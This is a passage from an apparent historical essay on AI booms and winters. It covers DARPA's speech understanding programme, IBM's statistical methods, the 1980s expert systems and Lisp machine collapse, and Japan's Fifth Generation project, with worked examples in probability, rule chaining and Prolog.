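In a 1969 letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?", Pierce also attacked the field of speech recognition for pursuing a goal it had no sound way to reach. DARPA still funded work towards that goal through its Speech Understanding Research programme, which ran from 1971 to 1976 and cost about $3 million a year, or $15 million in all. KubeDojo's online history, *The DARPA SUR Program*, names the main contractors as Carnegie Mellon University, the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) and System Development Corporation (SDC), which worked with the Stanford Research Institute.

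The programme was unusual in having numerical targets from the start. A study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon proposed that within five years a system should:

- accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many speakers;
- handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words, within a limited task and an artificial grammar;
- make semantic errors, meaning that it misunderstood what the speaker wanted, in fewer than 10 per cent of cases;
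- use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech.

Newell's group was asking a great deal, because researchers had almost no experience with connected speech.

Most of the teams followed the AI thinking of the day and tried to give the computer knowledge. Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay-II, for example, had separate modules for sounds, words, grammar and meaning, which posted guesses to a shared memory and built on one another's. Harpy, a simpler system from the same university, performed better.

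Harpy's designers did most of the work in advance. They started with a grammar that defined every sentence a user could say. A program compiled this grammar into one network, in which each route from start to finish was a permitted sentence. The program then replaced each word with its possible pronunciations and adjusted the sounds where words met. The finished network had about 15,000 states, each representing a speech sound at a particular place in a sentence.

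When a person spoke, Harpy cut the signal into short segments and compared each one with stored patterns of speech sounds. It followed many routes through the network at once, adding to each route's score according to how well the next segment matched. After each segment it dropped the routes that scored well below the best one, a method called beam search. At the end it traced the best route back to the beginning and read off the words. Beam search can discard the right answer if the first sounds are unclear, but by keeping the number of routes manageable, it contained the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had thought so damaging.

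In the 1976 tests, Harpy handled a 1,011-word vocabulary from five speakers with about 5 per cent semantic errors. It used roughly 28 million instructions for each second of speech, less than a tenth of its allowance, but on the computers of the time this took more than a minute. Hearsay-II came fairly close to Harpy's performance. BBN's system understood 44 per cent of its test sentences and SDC's understood 24 per cent.

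### Why there was no second programme

The programme ran to its planned end in 1976, and DARPA declined to pay for a follow-on. In one popular story, DARPA cancelled a Carnegie Mellon contract in 1974 because it felt duped. The story is wrong about the cancellation but right about the complaint. DARPA had hoped for something like a system that would take spoken commands from a pilot, and Harpy recognised speech only if the words came in an order that its grammar allowed.

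If the grammar included "give me papers about chess" but not "any chess papers?", the second request would match no route in the network, even though its words were familiar and its phrasing natural. Harpy could at best match the request to a permitted sentence that sounded similar. Allowing more sentences would have meant compiling a larger network, with more routes to confuse. A sponsor could reasonably doubt that such a system would develop into one for a cockpit.

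The researchers could reply that Harpy had met the 1971 targets, which explicitly allowed an artificial grammar and a narrow task. Nobody had promised free conversation by 1976. They could also argue that DARPA should have written a test for a pilot's assistant if it wanted one.

The scores were also hard to compare. At a typical point in a sentence, Harpy's grammar left about 33 possible next words, while BBN's left about 196. BBN's task was therefore much harder, so its 44 per cent was not simply a worse result than Harpy's 95. The targets set the vocabulary size but not how far a grammar could narrow the choice of words, which affects the difficulty at least as much. The researchers were right about the wording of the targets, but DARPA had better grounds for doubting that Harpy was close to military use. Because DARPA's director wanted military results, those doubts were probably enough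 to end its support.

Other parts of the government kept some interest. The navy and NASA later held a symposium that grew partly out of discussions at a DARPA speech workshop (*Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Applications*). Holmes (1992), in *Natural Language Processing in Speech Understanding Systems*, reports a later view that the programme had contributed more to AI than to speech science.

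### IBM drops the linguists

The method that eventually worked came mainly from IBM. According to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, which draws on the media scholar Xiaochang Li, IBM was losing business to makers of smaller computers during the 1970s and wanted new uses for its powerful mainframes. Speech recognition looked like a suitable one. Fred Jelinek, who directed IBM's speech recognition group and joked that his systems improved every time he fired a linguist, chose to have a computer learn from data instead of writing down what experts knew about language.

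Jelinek's group treated recognition as a problem of probability. Given a sound $S$, the computer should choose the word sequence $W$ that is most probable, which means the one with the highest $P(W \mid S)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(W \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(S)}.$$

$P(S)$ is the same for every choice of words $W$, so the computer only has to find the $W$ that maximises $P(S \mid W)\,P(W)$. Here $P(S \mid W)$ is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and $P(W)$ is the probability that anyone would say them.

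Say that a speaker pauses slightly in the wrong place, and the computer has to choose between two sentences. With invented numbers:

| Candidate W | P(sound given W) | P(W) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "she sold ice cream" | 0.02 | 0.000004 | 0.00000008 |
| "she sold I scream" | 0.03 | 0.000000001 | 0.00000000003 |

The second sentence matches the sound better, but people say the first far more often. The product is about 2,700 times higher for the first, so the computer chooses correctly without knowing anything about ice cream.

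IBM estimated $P(W)$ by counting how often words followed one another in a large body of text. For $P(S \mid W)$ it used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a series of unseen states, each with its own probabilities of producing certain sounds and of leading to the next state. Training adjusts those probabilities to fit recordings. Government money had also helped here, according to Speech Technology Magazine's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*, which traces the model to 1960s cryptography research.

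Text was scarce before the web. IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents, which it had made machine-readable while defending itself against antitrust cases. By 1984, Haigh writes, the group could reliably transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, although each sentence took a mainframe all night to process.

In the late 1980s the group applied the same idea to translation. To translate a French sentence $F$, the computer searched for the English sentence $E$ that maximised $P(F \mid E)\,P(E)$. The group estimated the first factor from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages, and the second from English text, so nobody had to write rules of French grammar. Yngve had written in a 1964 paper, which ALPAC quoted, that adequate translation would have to wait for a machine that understood the text. IBM made progress without such a machine.

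IBM did not regard the speech work as AI. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) notes that researchers who used statistical and pattern-recognition techniques often did not consider themselves AI researchers. A count of AI projects in those years would therefore have missed some of the work that mattered most to later AI.

### What came back, and how late

DARPA returned to speech in the mid-1980s, during its Strategic Computing Initiative. KubeDojo credits a programme manager, Charles Wayne, with restarting the funding around shared evaluation, in which every team is tested on the same material. This left much less room for the kind of argument that had followed Harpy. By about 1992, according to Haigh, statistical methods had displaced handwritten rules in mainstream language research. By the end of the decade, Dragon NaturallySpeaking could produce a usable transcript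 of continuous speech on a personal computer. Its makers included veterans of the speech teams at IBM and Carnegie Mellon. DARPA's speech funding fell again in the late 1990s, but by then speech recognition products had paying customers.

Work on both goals continued after the US government withdrew its support, and researchers reached them by a method that the cancelled programmes had not favoured. But DARPA had funded an early form of that method alongside the approaches it preferred. During its programme, James Baker built a speech recogniser based on a Markov model at Carnegie Mellon. Harpy's designers borrowed from Baker's recogniser, and he later co-founded the company behind Dragon.

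IBM's statistical translation came about twenty years after the ALPAC report, and usable home dictation came about twenty years after Harpy. The cuts probably did not cause most of that wait. A method that needed a mainframe all night to process one sentence in 1984 would have been unusable in 1966, and more money for handwritten rules would have done little to change that. Earlier spending on large collections of text might have helped. In his 1966 statement, Pierce asked for work with larger grammars, dictionaries and bodies of text, because small experiments had proved "seriously deceptive". The goals were delayed, though perhaps not by much, while handwritten rules were derailed as the main route to them.

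Two official verdicts of failure ended neither technology, which gives some support to the view that AGI is inevitable. That support is limited, because nobody was trying to stop translation or dictation. The agencies had only decided not to fund them, and a rich company with computers to sell was free to continue. Both goals were also narrow enough that a partial success, such as a rough translation or a dictated letter, was worth money. These cases don't show whether a sponsor would wait as patiently for a general intelligence that was of no use until finished.

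## Expert systems and the Lisp machine collapse, 1980–1993

Officials stopped funding machine translation and speech understanding largely because they saw no useful product coming. In the 1980s, however, companies were buying AI products. They bought expert systems, which apply rules elicited from human specialists to a narrow field, and some paid more than $100,000 for a single computer designed to run AI programs. The market still collapsed, so it is a good test of the idea that paying customers protect AI from winters.

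People could want an expert system without believing in AGI. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did the most to promote expert systems, focused on automating the work of particular experts, starting with scientists and doctors. Feigenbaum believed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match the decisions of a highly skilled professional.

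### Rules, working memory and an inference engine

Most programs contain knowledge about their subject, but in a form that suits only one purpose. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, give the example of a payroll program. It may apply the tax rules perfectly well, yet a programmer would have to recode it before it could work out how much tax an employee would save with two more deductions. An expert system keeps its knowledge apart from the machinery that uses it, and has three parts:

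- The *rule base* holds general knowledge of the field as if-then rules.
- The *working memory* holds the facts of the case in hand, plus whatever the program has worked out so far.
- The *inference engine* compares the rules with the working memory, picks a rule whose conditions match, carries it out and starts again. It contains no knowledge of the field, so the same engine can run rules about blood infections or about insurance.

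Suppose a garage wants a program to deal with cars that will not start, and writes three rules:

1. If the starter is silent and the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and less than five years old, then recharge it.
3. If the battery is flat and at least five years old, then replace it.

A driver enters three facts: the starter is silent, the headlights are dim and the battery is six years old. On the first cycle only rule 1 matches, and the program adds "the battery is flat" to its working memory. Now rule 3 matches as well, so on the second cycle the program recommends a new battery. No other rule applies, and it stops. (This is forward chaining, from facts to conclusions. Other expert systems use backward chaining, which starts from a possible conclusion and looks for facts to support it.)

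A second driver enters the same three facts, but this car has a charged battery and corroded terminals that block the current. A mechanic who lifted the bonnet would clean the terminals. The program has no rules about corrosion, so it goes through the same two cycles and recommends a new battery, without warning that the case is unusual.

The garage can add a fourth rule to clean the terminals if they are corroded. But rule 1 still matches, so the program would now recommend both cleaning the terminals and buying a battery. Somebody also has to change rule 1 so that it applies only when the terminals are clean. This takes a minute with four rules, but with thousands it is hard to know which old rules will conflict with a new one.

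Expert systems had a weakness that researchers call brittleness. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), a conference paper that compares the expert systems boom with the present one, describes the systems' results as unreliable at best once a case reached the edge of their knowledge. The systems also lacked common sense and could not learn, so people had to update them by hand whenever the world changed.

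"Knowledge engineers" tried out each draft of an expert's rules on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules that had led to it and asked the expert what to change.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

XCON, also known as R1, did the most to persuade businesses that expert systems were useful. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who later sat on the 1984 "Dark Ages" panel, built it for the minicomputer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). A typical DEC VAX computer had about 90 components, with many constraints on how they could fit together, and orders often left out something the machine needed. XCON took a customer's order, added the missing parts and produced diagrams for the technician assembling the computer.

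*R1* (McDermott, 1980) translates two of XCON's rules into English. Under one of them, roughly, if the program is assigning devices and finds an unassigned dual-port disk drive and two free controllers of the right type, it should connect the drive to both. Rules like this were enough to find an acceptable next move at almost every step, so XCON seldom had to undo one arrangement and try another, and it avoided most of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described. An average order took 1,056 rule firings and two and a half minutes of processor time.

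In late 1979 six experts checked XCON's work on 50 orders, spending an hour or two on each. They found 12 errors in its knowledge. After the rules responsible were corrected, XCON configured the orders properly, and DEC put it to regular use. DEC had already tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a page of teaching notes from Middlesex University. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy.

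The Middlesex notes put XCON's savings at $25 million a year, while Haigh reports that DEC boasted of more than $40 million. DEC's figure covers XCON and a related system, which may explain some of the gap. By either estimate, the savings were large enough that almost every textbook and magazine article on expert systems mentioned XCON.

XCON's rule base kept growing. In June 1980 McDermott counted 772 rules, including the 480 configuration rules that Haigh gives for the first release and the general rules the program needed to use them. Soloway et al. (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that seven years later XCON had 6,200 rules, and that about half of them changed every year. That is about eight times as many rules as in 1980, with about 12 changed every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was writing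 a successor in a new language meant to make maintenance easier.

Haigh writes that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. At a generous guess of $100,000 a year each, they would have cost about $6 million, well below either estimate of the savings. So XCON was a good investment for DEC. But DEC could spread the cost of its rules over tens of thousands of orders for complicated computers. A company with a smaller problem would have needed some of the same skills for a fraction of the benefit.

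### An industry with real sales

Start-ups rushed to sell other companies tools for building expert systems like XCON. Many sold "shells", which are expert systems without the rules. The idea came from Mycin, a Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections. Feigenbaum's group had removed its medical knowledge but kept the inference engine, so a customer could add rules about another subject. Peter Hart, who co-founded one of the start-ups, recalled that new companies seemed to appear "one a week". Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project helped to increase both public and private funding.

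Senator puts investment in the field at around $1 billion in 1985. Expert system sales that year were $74 million, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), the fullest account of the companies. The MIT thesis is based on press reports and more than twenty interviews. Vendors' sales exclude what IBM, General Motors, DEC and others spent on building systems for themselves, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

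In 1986, forecasts for the whole AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, but Phillips puts actual revenue at around $400 million. That was a fifth of even the lowest forecast, though the industry did have customers.

The press called the four leading shell companies, Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Carnegie Group and Inference, the "Gang of Four". Investors were keen on them. IntelliCorp raised $9 million on the stock market in December 1983 and another $22.7 million two years later, although it had made no profit since its founding in 1980. Teknowledge went public in March 1986 at 81 times its annualised operating earnings. IntelliCorp's main shell, KEE, cost $60,000, and Teknowledge's cheaper shell, M.1, cost $12,000. At first, Teknowledge's salespeople demonstrated M.1 to large corporations with a program that chose a wine to go with dinner.

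In 1988 Teknowledge took in $14 million and lost $10 million. IntelliCorp earned almost $1 million on revenue of $22 million in 1989, but it never made an annual profit again. Carnegie Group had not yet made an annual profit by 1989.

Expert-system companies earned much of their income from consulting. Services made up half of Teknowledge's sales in the second half of 1985, and software only a quarter. Custom work made up 90 per cent of Carnegie Group's revenue in 1986. Inference's consulting unit earned all of the company's profit between 1988 and 1990. Investors had valued these firms as software companies, which can produce another copy of a program at almost no cost. But the firms were turning into consultancies, which have to hire more people to grow.

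Some of the expert-system companies' biggest customers were also their shareholders. DEC, Ford, Boeing, Texas Instruments and the telephone company US West all bought stakes in Carnegie Group, which did most of its work for them. Sales to shareholders are weaker evidence of wide demand than sales to customers with no stake in the company. They also left a supplier badly exposed if a major investor stopped buying. Applied Expert Systems, which made software for financial planners, lost its main client and investor, Travelers Insurance, after a change in tax law. Its annual revenue fell from $8–9 million to $2 million "in a day".

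### A computer built for one language

The largest of the new AI companies sold hardware. AI researchers mostly programmed in Lisp, a language designed to handle symbols and lists as well as numbers. A Lisp variable can hold a number, a word or a list, and a list can grow while the program runs. This flexibility suited researchers, who often did not know in advance what their data would look like, but it made Lisp programs run slowly and use a lot of memory on ordinary computers.

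Before adding two values, a Lisp system has to check that both are numbers, which takes an ordinary processor several extra instructions. A language that fixes the type of each variable beforehand does not need this check. From 1974, Tom Knight and Richard Greenblatt at MIT developed a machine that did the checking in hardware. It used 4 bits of every 32 to tag each piece of data with its type, and could examine the tags while adding the values.

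*Symbolics, Inc*, a case study by Graylin, Kjolaas and other MIT students, describes other advantages. On the PDP-10, the main alternative, Lisp programs could address only 2<sup>18</sup> memory locations, or about 262,000, too few for a large expert system. The Lisp machine removed that limit. It also had special instructions for garbage collection, the recovery of memory that a program no longer needs. Its compiled programs were shorter, with a small test function taking 160 bits on Knight's machine and 576 on the PDP-10. Programmers got a computer to themselves, with a mouse, windows and tools that let them pause a program, correct it and resume.

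Two companies grew out of the MIT laboratory in 1980, Symbolics and the smaller Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). LMI sold about a dozen machines in its first year at $100,000 each. Xerox and Texas Instruments joined in. By 1986 Phillips puts the market at $200 million, of which Symbolics had 58 per cent. That agrees well with the company's own revenue, which Graylin and colleagues give for the year of its peak and the two years after it:

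| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

Symbolics' product sales fell by 45 per cent in two years. Growth in training and consulting made up for only a little over a quarter of the drop, and the company lost more than $25 million in fiscal 1987.

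The main cause of the collapse was competition from general-purpose workstations made by companies such as Sun and Apollo. In 1988 a Symbolics 3600-series machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while a Sun that ran Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000 and could also do other work. Customers left because the Sun had become good enough at less than half the price, although engineers still thought the Symbolics machine was much better for writing Lisp. Ordinary computers did not suddenly become faster at Lisp in 1987, the year people often give for the collapse. Greater speed came later, because Sun and its suppliers could spread the cost of each new generation of chips over a far larger market. By 1999 a standard DEC computer could emulate a Symbolics machine in software about as fast as the original had ever run.

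Symbolics cut its prices, but each cut reduced the income it needed to design the next machine. Its lowest price fell from $140,000 in 1981 to about $40,000 by 1987. Phillips writes that by then everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. Harvey Newquist, who edited a newsletter on the industry, thought in 1988 that the 7,000 or so Lisp machines in the world might outnumber the experienced Lisp programmers.

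LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Xerox closed its Lisp spin-off in 1989, and Texas Instruments dropped its machine in 1991. Symbolics put its processor on boards that fitted into Suns and Macintoshes, and returned to profit for a time. It had signed ten-year office leases in 1986 because it expected to grow, and could not easily sublet the offices. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 1993.

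Mismanagement at Symbolics surely hastened the collapse, but it does not easily explain why four makers with very different managers all left the market within six years. Two of them, Xerox and Texas Instruments, were large companies with other businesses. Graylin and colleagues blame the management of Symbolics, which spent twice the industry average on research in 1987, designed its own monitors and refused for years to sell its admired software without the hardware. Knight, however, thought that Symbolics would probably have struggled even under better leadership.

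Public money had also inflated the sales figures. Many buyers of Symbolics machines were researchers funded by the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defence programme known as "Star Wars", whose officials did not insist on cost-effective results. These sales depended on a sponsor's patience, much as research grants do.

### Why the software companies failed too

Cheap workstations explain the fate of the Lisp machine makers, but they should have helped companies that sold expert system software, whose customers no longer needed to buy a special computer. Phillips argues that the software companies stayed with Lisp too long, though corporate computer departments neither knew it nor wanted to learn it. Several did. Palladian, which sold a $95,000 program that advised on capital spending, did not move off Lisp in time and closed in 1989. But Lisp cannot have been the only problem.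 Teknowledge announced in 1985 that it would abandon Lisp for the mainstream language C, before any other major expert systems company, and its M.1 already ran on personal computers, yet it lost $10 million three years later.

Senator puts more weight on the fact that the shells came without knowledge. Acquiring that knowledge made up most of the cost of an expert system, and vendors left it to their customers. IntelliCorp tried to teach its customers through apprenticeships, but its own engineers built, or closely helped to build, most of the successful systems that used KEE. Phillips finds that very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s went into service. Companies that sold a finished product could also fail. Palladian, whose software contained the expertise of MIT management professors, asked $136,000 for a copy of its second program, on manufacturing, and sold the whole product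 to Carnegie Group for $30,000 in the same year.

The shortage of specialists raised costs, because companies that had hoped to save on experts had to hire new ones at wages the boom had driven up. But such shortages are common when a technology is new and usually ease if demand continues, so this one explains a slow start better than a collapse.

Brittleness and the cost of maintenance are more fundamental, and they are one problem. Because a program fails on cases just outside its rules, its owner has to keep adding rules, and each addition makes the next one harder. XCON shows that a company could tolerate this if the task was narrow, the savings were large and technicians could catch mistakes. American Express was in a similar position with its system for approving credit card purchases, which returned 45 to 67 per cent on the investment through productivity savings. Few tasks were so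 favourable. In medicine, Senator points out, even a program that diagnosed perfectly would have saved doctors little, because diagnosis is a small part of their work.

This explanation fits the evidence best, but its most reliable numbers come from DEC, which could afford to maintain its rules. Most companies that couldn't afford maintenance left no record of how many rules they had.

In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) summarises a different account by the computer scientist James Hendler, who names three causes: cuts in US government funding in the 1970s, whose effects took five to ten years to appear; AI researchers who "disowned" expert systems once industry had made them work; and cheaper hardware, which upset the established order in research. The first is hard to reconcile with the early 1980s, when government money for AI was plentiful again. The second explains why AI got so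 little credit for its successes better than it explains why customers stopped buying.

### The database comparison

Haigh suggests that comparing expert systems with relational databases is a better way to test these explanations. A relational database stores information in linked tables, such as one of customers and another of their orders, and lets people ask questions that its designers did not foresee. Both technologies began with bold ideas that many people thought impractical. Researchers then built impressive prototypes of both, with the database prototypes coming from IBM and the University of California, Berkeley. Start-ups with close ties to universities brought both to market at about the same time, and pioneers of both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Yet relational databases became standard business tools, and Oracle, which sold them, grew into one of the world's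 most successful companies.

Database companies survived despite having academic founders, facing early doubts about practicality, and selling a product that, like an expert system shell, starts out empty. These traits are therefore weak explanations for the failure of expert systems. Haigh thinks the difference is that most companies could not build up the skills to use expert systems effectively.

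Expert systems probably also suffered because they demanded more work from customers than databases did. A company fills a database in the course of ordinary business, as clerks enter orders and payments they would have to record anyway. To fill a rule base, it has to take experts away from their work and pay somebody to turn what they know into rules. A clerk can change a customer's address in a database without breaking any other row, but a rule added when a product changes can spoil an old one, as the garage's fourth rule showed. Databases therefore tended to become more useful as they grew, whereas large rule bases became harder to manage.

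AI had a market in the 1980s. The leading companies sold tens of millions of dollars' worth of products and services a year, and Symbolics passed $100 million. But this revenue did not prevent a winter when customers could not sustain the products they had bought. A first sale shows that a buyer has a budget and hopes for the product. Renewals and further orders are much better evidence that the money will last, provided customers pay for them out of what the product earns or saves.

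### Rule engines under other names

Rule-based programming survived the collapse of the expert systems industry. NASA wanted to use Inference's shell, ART, for the space shuttle, but ART ran on a Lisp machine and NASA needed a version for ordinary computers. NASA built a clone called CLIPS and licensed it cheaply, and it spread widely. Companies such as Trilogy and i2 sold software with the rules for one line of business built in, and planned from the start for the consulting that customers would need. Inference itself found a market in software for call centres. Oracle and other database companies, whose products had prospered, added rule processing as a feature.

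Few of these businesses advertised their work as AI. Phillips took her title from an industry joke that once a program worked, nobody called it artificial intelligence any more. All of the Gang of Four have since closed, sold their assets or been absorbed by other companies. IntelliCorp was the last, in 2019.

Rules remained in use as a modest part of other software, while the hope of building a general intelligence from them survived mainly in Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common sense by hand. This result is awkward for both sides of the argument about inevitability. Customers kept using the profitable parts of the technology, as a believer in inevitability would expect, but those parts were no longer a step towards AGI.

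Senator distinguishes three ways for a boom to end: disillusionment, when inflated hopes fail; realism, when people learn a technology's limits and the boom subsides gradually; and explosion, when the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. He classes expert systems under disillusionment and thinks it conceivable that large language models will end in explosion. He also notes that some of the world's richest companies make today's specialised AI chips, which work alongside other computing equipment, whereas Lisp machines were produced in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories. A modern chipmaker is therefore much less likely to lose out, as Symbolics did, to a cheaper general-purpose rival with a far larger market. Teknowledge's customers had trouble making its software worth the upkeep on any computer, so better chips would not have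 saved the company.

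## Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992

The Japanese government funded specialised AI computers for eleven years without requiring anyone to buy one, while over much the same period the makers of Lisp machines had to find customers every year. The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project therefore tests what happens when a sponsor stays patient, which the American and British cases could not.

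### The plan and the money

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had long helped Japanese computer firms catch up with Western ones. By the late 1970s they largely had, and MITI wanted its next programme to take the lead. At its request, JIPDEC, a non-profit body that promoted the computer industry, set up a committee to plan a machine that would break with existing designs. Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, says the planners met well over a hundred times between 1979 and 1981 (reported in Kahaner, 1993, *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*). They called the machine "fifth generation" because four generations of hardware had come before it, from vacuum tubes to very dense silicon chips.

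MITI presented the plan at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, and on 14 April 1982 it launched the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to carry it out. In *The fifth generation*, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) describe visiting that August and finding forty researchers, on loan for three years from eight electronics firms and two national laboratories. The director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, had insisted that everyone but himself be under thirty-five. When his hardware team proposed to build its first machine in two years, a schedule the team already thought reckless, he became furious and demanded it in a year and a half.

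Some of the firms did not share his confidence. They expected the project to embarrass Japan and had sent people only because MITI pressured them. This mattered later because the same firms would have had to turn the results into products.

The project cost ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million), according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). That is close to the $450 million that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had reported the government planned to contribute. They had also expected industry to match or even double that sum, but Furukawa writes that MITI covered each year's entire budget.

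### What MITI promised and what foreigners heard

ICOT had ten years to build a prototype with about a thousand processors that could make 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second (a unit explained below).

The planners also published a much grander vision. The official English summary (JIPDEC, 1982) listed what people would need from computers in the 1990s. The machines would take in speech and pictures, converse in everyday language, translate, write programs from a description of what the user wanted, and learn, associate and infer as people do. Their intelligence would "approach that of a human being". Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, quotes a version by the committee's chairman, Tohru Moto-oka, in which the machines' intelligence would "match" a human being's. That comes close to a promise of AGI, although nobody set a test for it.

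Feigenbaum, the promoter of expert systems, and McCorduck, a writer on AI, followed the Japanese documents closely in their list of abilities, but they added certainty and alarm. JIPDEC had called it "quite natural to hope" for a great leap in about ten years, whereas Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that the machines "are going to be intelligent" and that Japan's survival as a nation was at stake. They told American readers, "We can decide when we shall participate, not if." This is an early, unqualified statement of the argument that competition makes intelligent machines inevitable.

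Gaines complains that much of the press confused the project with a separate MITI programme to build a conventional supercomputer for arithmetic. John McCarthy, in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), found the project's central phrase, "knowledge information processing", vague. Foreign exaggeration explains some of the later disappointment, but the promises in the official documents were enough to disappoint people on their own.

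### Programming in logic

A conventional program lists the steps a computer should take. In logic programming, people write down facts and rules, and the computer works out for itself which steps will answer a question. Here is a family in Prolog, the best-known logic language, with the facts on one line and a rule on the next:

```
parent(aiko, jun).  parent(aiko, ken).  parent(ken, mari).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
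```

The facts make Aiko the parent of Jun and Ken, and Ken the parent of Mari. The rule means that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y, and that Y is a parent of Z. A user who wants to know Aiko's grandchildren types a query:

```
?- grandparent(aiko, W).
```

Prolog matches the query to the rule and looks for a child of Aiko. It finds Jun first, then looks for a child of Jun and finds none. So it goes back, tries Ken, finds Mari and returns Mari as the value of W. Prolog searches through alternatives automatically, without the programmer having to write instructions for going back. This was a large part of its attraction for AI, where so many programs consisted of search.

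A logical inference is roughly one step of this process, in which the computer takes a goal and tries to match it with a fact or a rule. The query above takes four inferences, so a machine that made 100 million a second could answer 25 million such queries in that time. The number of inferences per second doesn't measure how useful they are, since a computer can make millions of them a second while following rules that don't lead to an answer.

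Kowalski (1982) explained in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* that logic programming suited Japan's plans because its programs seemed well placed to exploit computers with many processors. For example, one processor could look up Jun's children while another looked up Ken's. ICOT hoped that people would use logic to state knowledge and that parallel hardware would run the same language.

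### What committed choice gave up

ICOT began with Prolog and soon ran into what Furukawa calls a serious problem, the lack of concurrency in Prolog's basic design. When Prolog reverses a choice, it has to undo everything that followed from it. This is easy enough on one processor. But if a processor has already sent a result to fifty others, and they have acted on it, the system has to find and reverse all their work. An operating system has a worse difficulty, since some of its actions, such as printing a page, can't be undone.

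Researchers in Britain and Israel had designed logic languages that avoided the problem with "committed choice". Each rule has a guard, a test that must succeed before the computer may use the rule. If several guards succeed, the computer picks one of their rules and permanently discards the others. Every result a processor sends out is therefore final, and other processors can safely build on it. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT designed a simpler language of this kind, Guarded Horn Clauses, which became the core of the project's main language, KL1.

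Committing to one choice meant losing Prolog's automatic search. Suppose a committed-choice program looking for a grandchild of Aiko picks Aiko's child Jun. If Jun has no child, the program fails, even if another of Aiko's children has one. A programmer can get the right answer by having the program collect all of Aiko's children in a list and check each one, but must then write the search that Prolog does automatically. According to Ueda's *Theory and Practice of Concurrent Systems*, ICOT deliberately exposed parallelism to programmers and involved them in it rather than hiding it.

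Furukawa considered the new language the project's most important achievement. It made the parallel machines workable, but it also weakened the original case for logic programming, because a programmer who has to organise both the search and the parallel work by hand has less reason to give up a familiar language.

### What ICOT built

ICOT first built a single-user workstation, the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), and wrote its whole operating system in an extended Prolog. It then connected PSI processors in a parallel prototype. Finally, it built five models of Parallel Inference Machine (PIM) to compare designs. The largest, PIM/p, had 512 processors. According to *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*, two others had 256 each and the smallest two had 16 each. The project reached its thousand processors only in the combined total of 1,056 across all five machines.

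ICOT's *What is PIM?* gives a speed of 300,000 to 600,000 steps a second for each processor of the two main models, on a small test program that joins lists. For the full PIM/p it gives about 250 million steps a second. That figure is one processor's speed multiplied by 512, which assumes that every processor stays busy, and real programs rarely achieve this. A foreign evaluator, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, put a PIM at about 100 million and judged that the project had more than met its target, but warned that these steps might not be quite the inferences the planners had in mind. The warning was fair, since a step in KL1 does not include the bookkeeping that lets Prolog go back and try alternatives. Even on the generous figure of 250 million, ICOT passed the bottom of its target range but reached only a quarter of the top.

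The software included about twenty parallel applications. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, considers a theorem prover called MGTP one of the most successful. Proof search is hard to divide among processors because nobody can predict which branches will grow, but in late 1991 MGTP's speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors. It later settled some open problems about quasigroups, algebraic structures whose multiplication tables contain each symbol once in every row and column. Another program, Helic-II, used the penal code and past cases to work out the judgments a court might reach on the facts of a criminal case. Others aligned protein sequences, managed databases and helped design chips.

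These were serious pieces of research, but none was a machine that could talk with its user about any subject, learn as people do or approach human intelligence.

### Why companies did not take it up

Ordinary computers caught up with ICOT's special hardware, as they had with the Lisp machines. In early 1993 Furukawa forecast the performance of inference machines in 2000, and his figures work out at about 2 million inferences a second for each processor. Standard hardware reached that speed the same year. In November ICOT released KLIC, a version of KL1 for ordinary computers, which Uchida reports ran at 2 million inferences a second on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on a DEC machine.

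On paper, 68 of those DEC machines would have equalled the full PIM/p, but they would have done worse on any task that needed constant communication. Kumon and Hatazawa (1994), in *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines*, found that KLIC's speed across several computers depended wholly on the general-purpose software that passed messages between them, whereas the PIMs had a network built for the purpose. But few customers had a problem that needed hundreds of processors doing inference together. ICOT also could not have stayed ahead on speed for long, because even in 1991, the project's most expensive year, its budget was well under 1 per cent of what Japan's electronics and communications industry spent on research and development.

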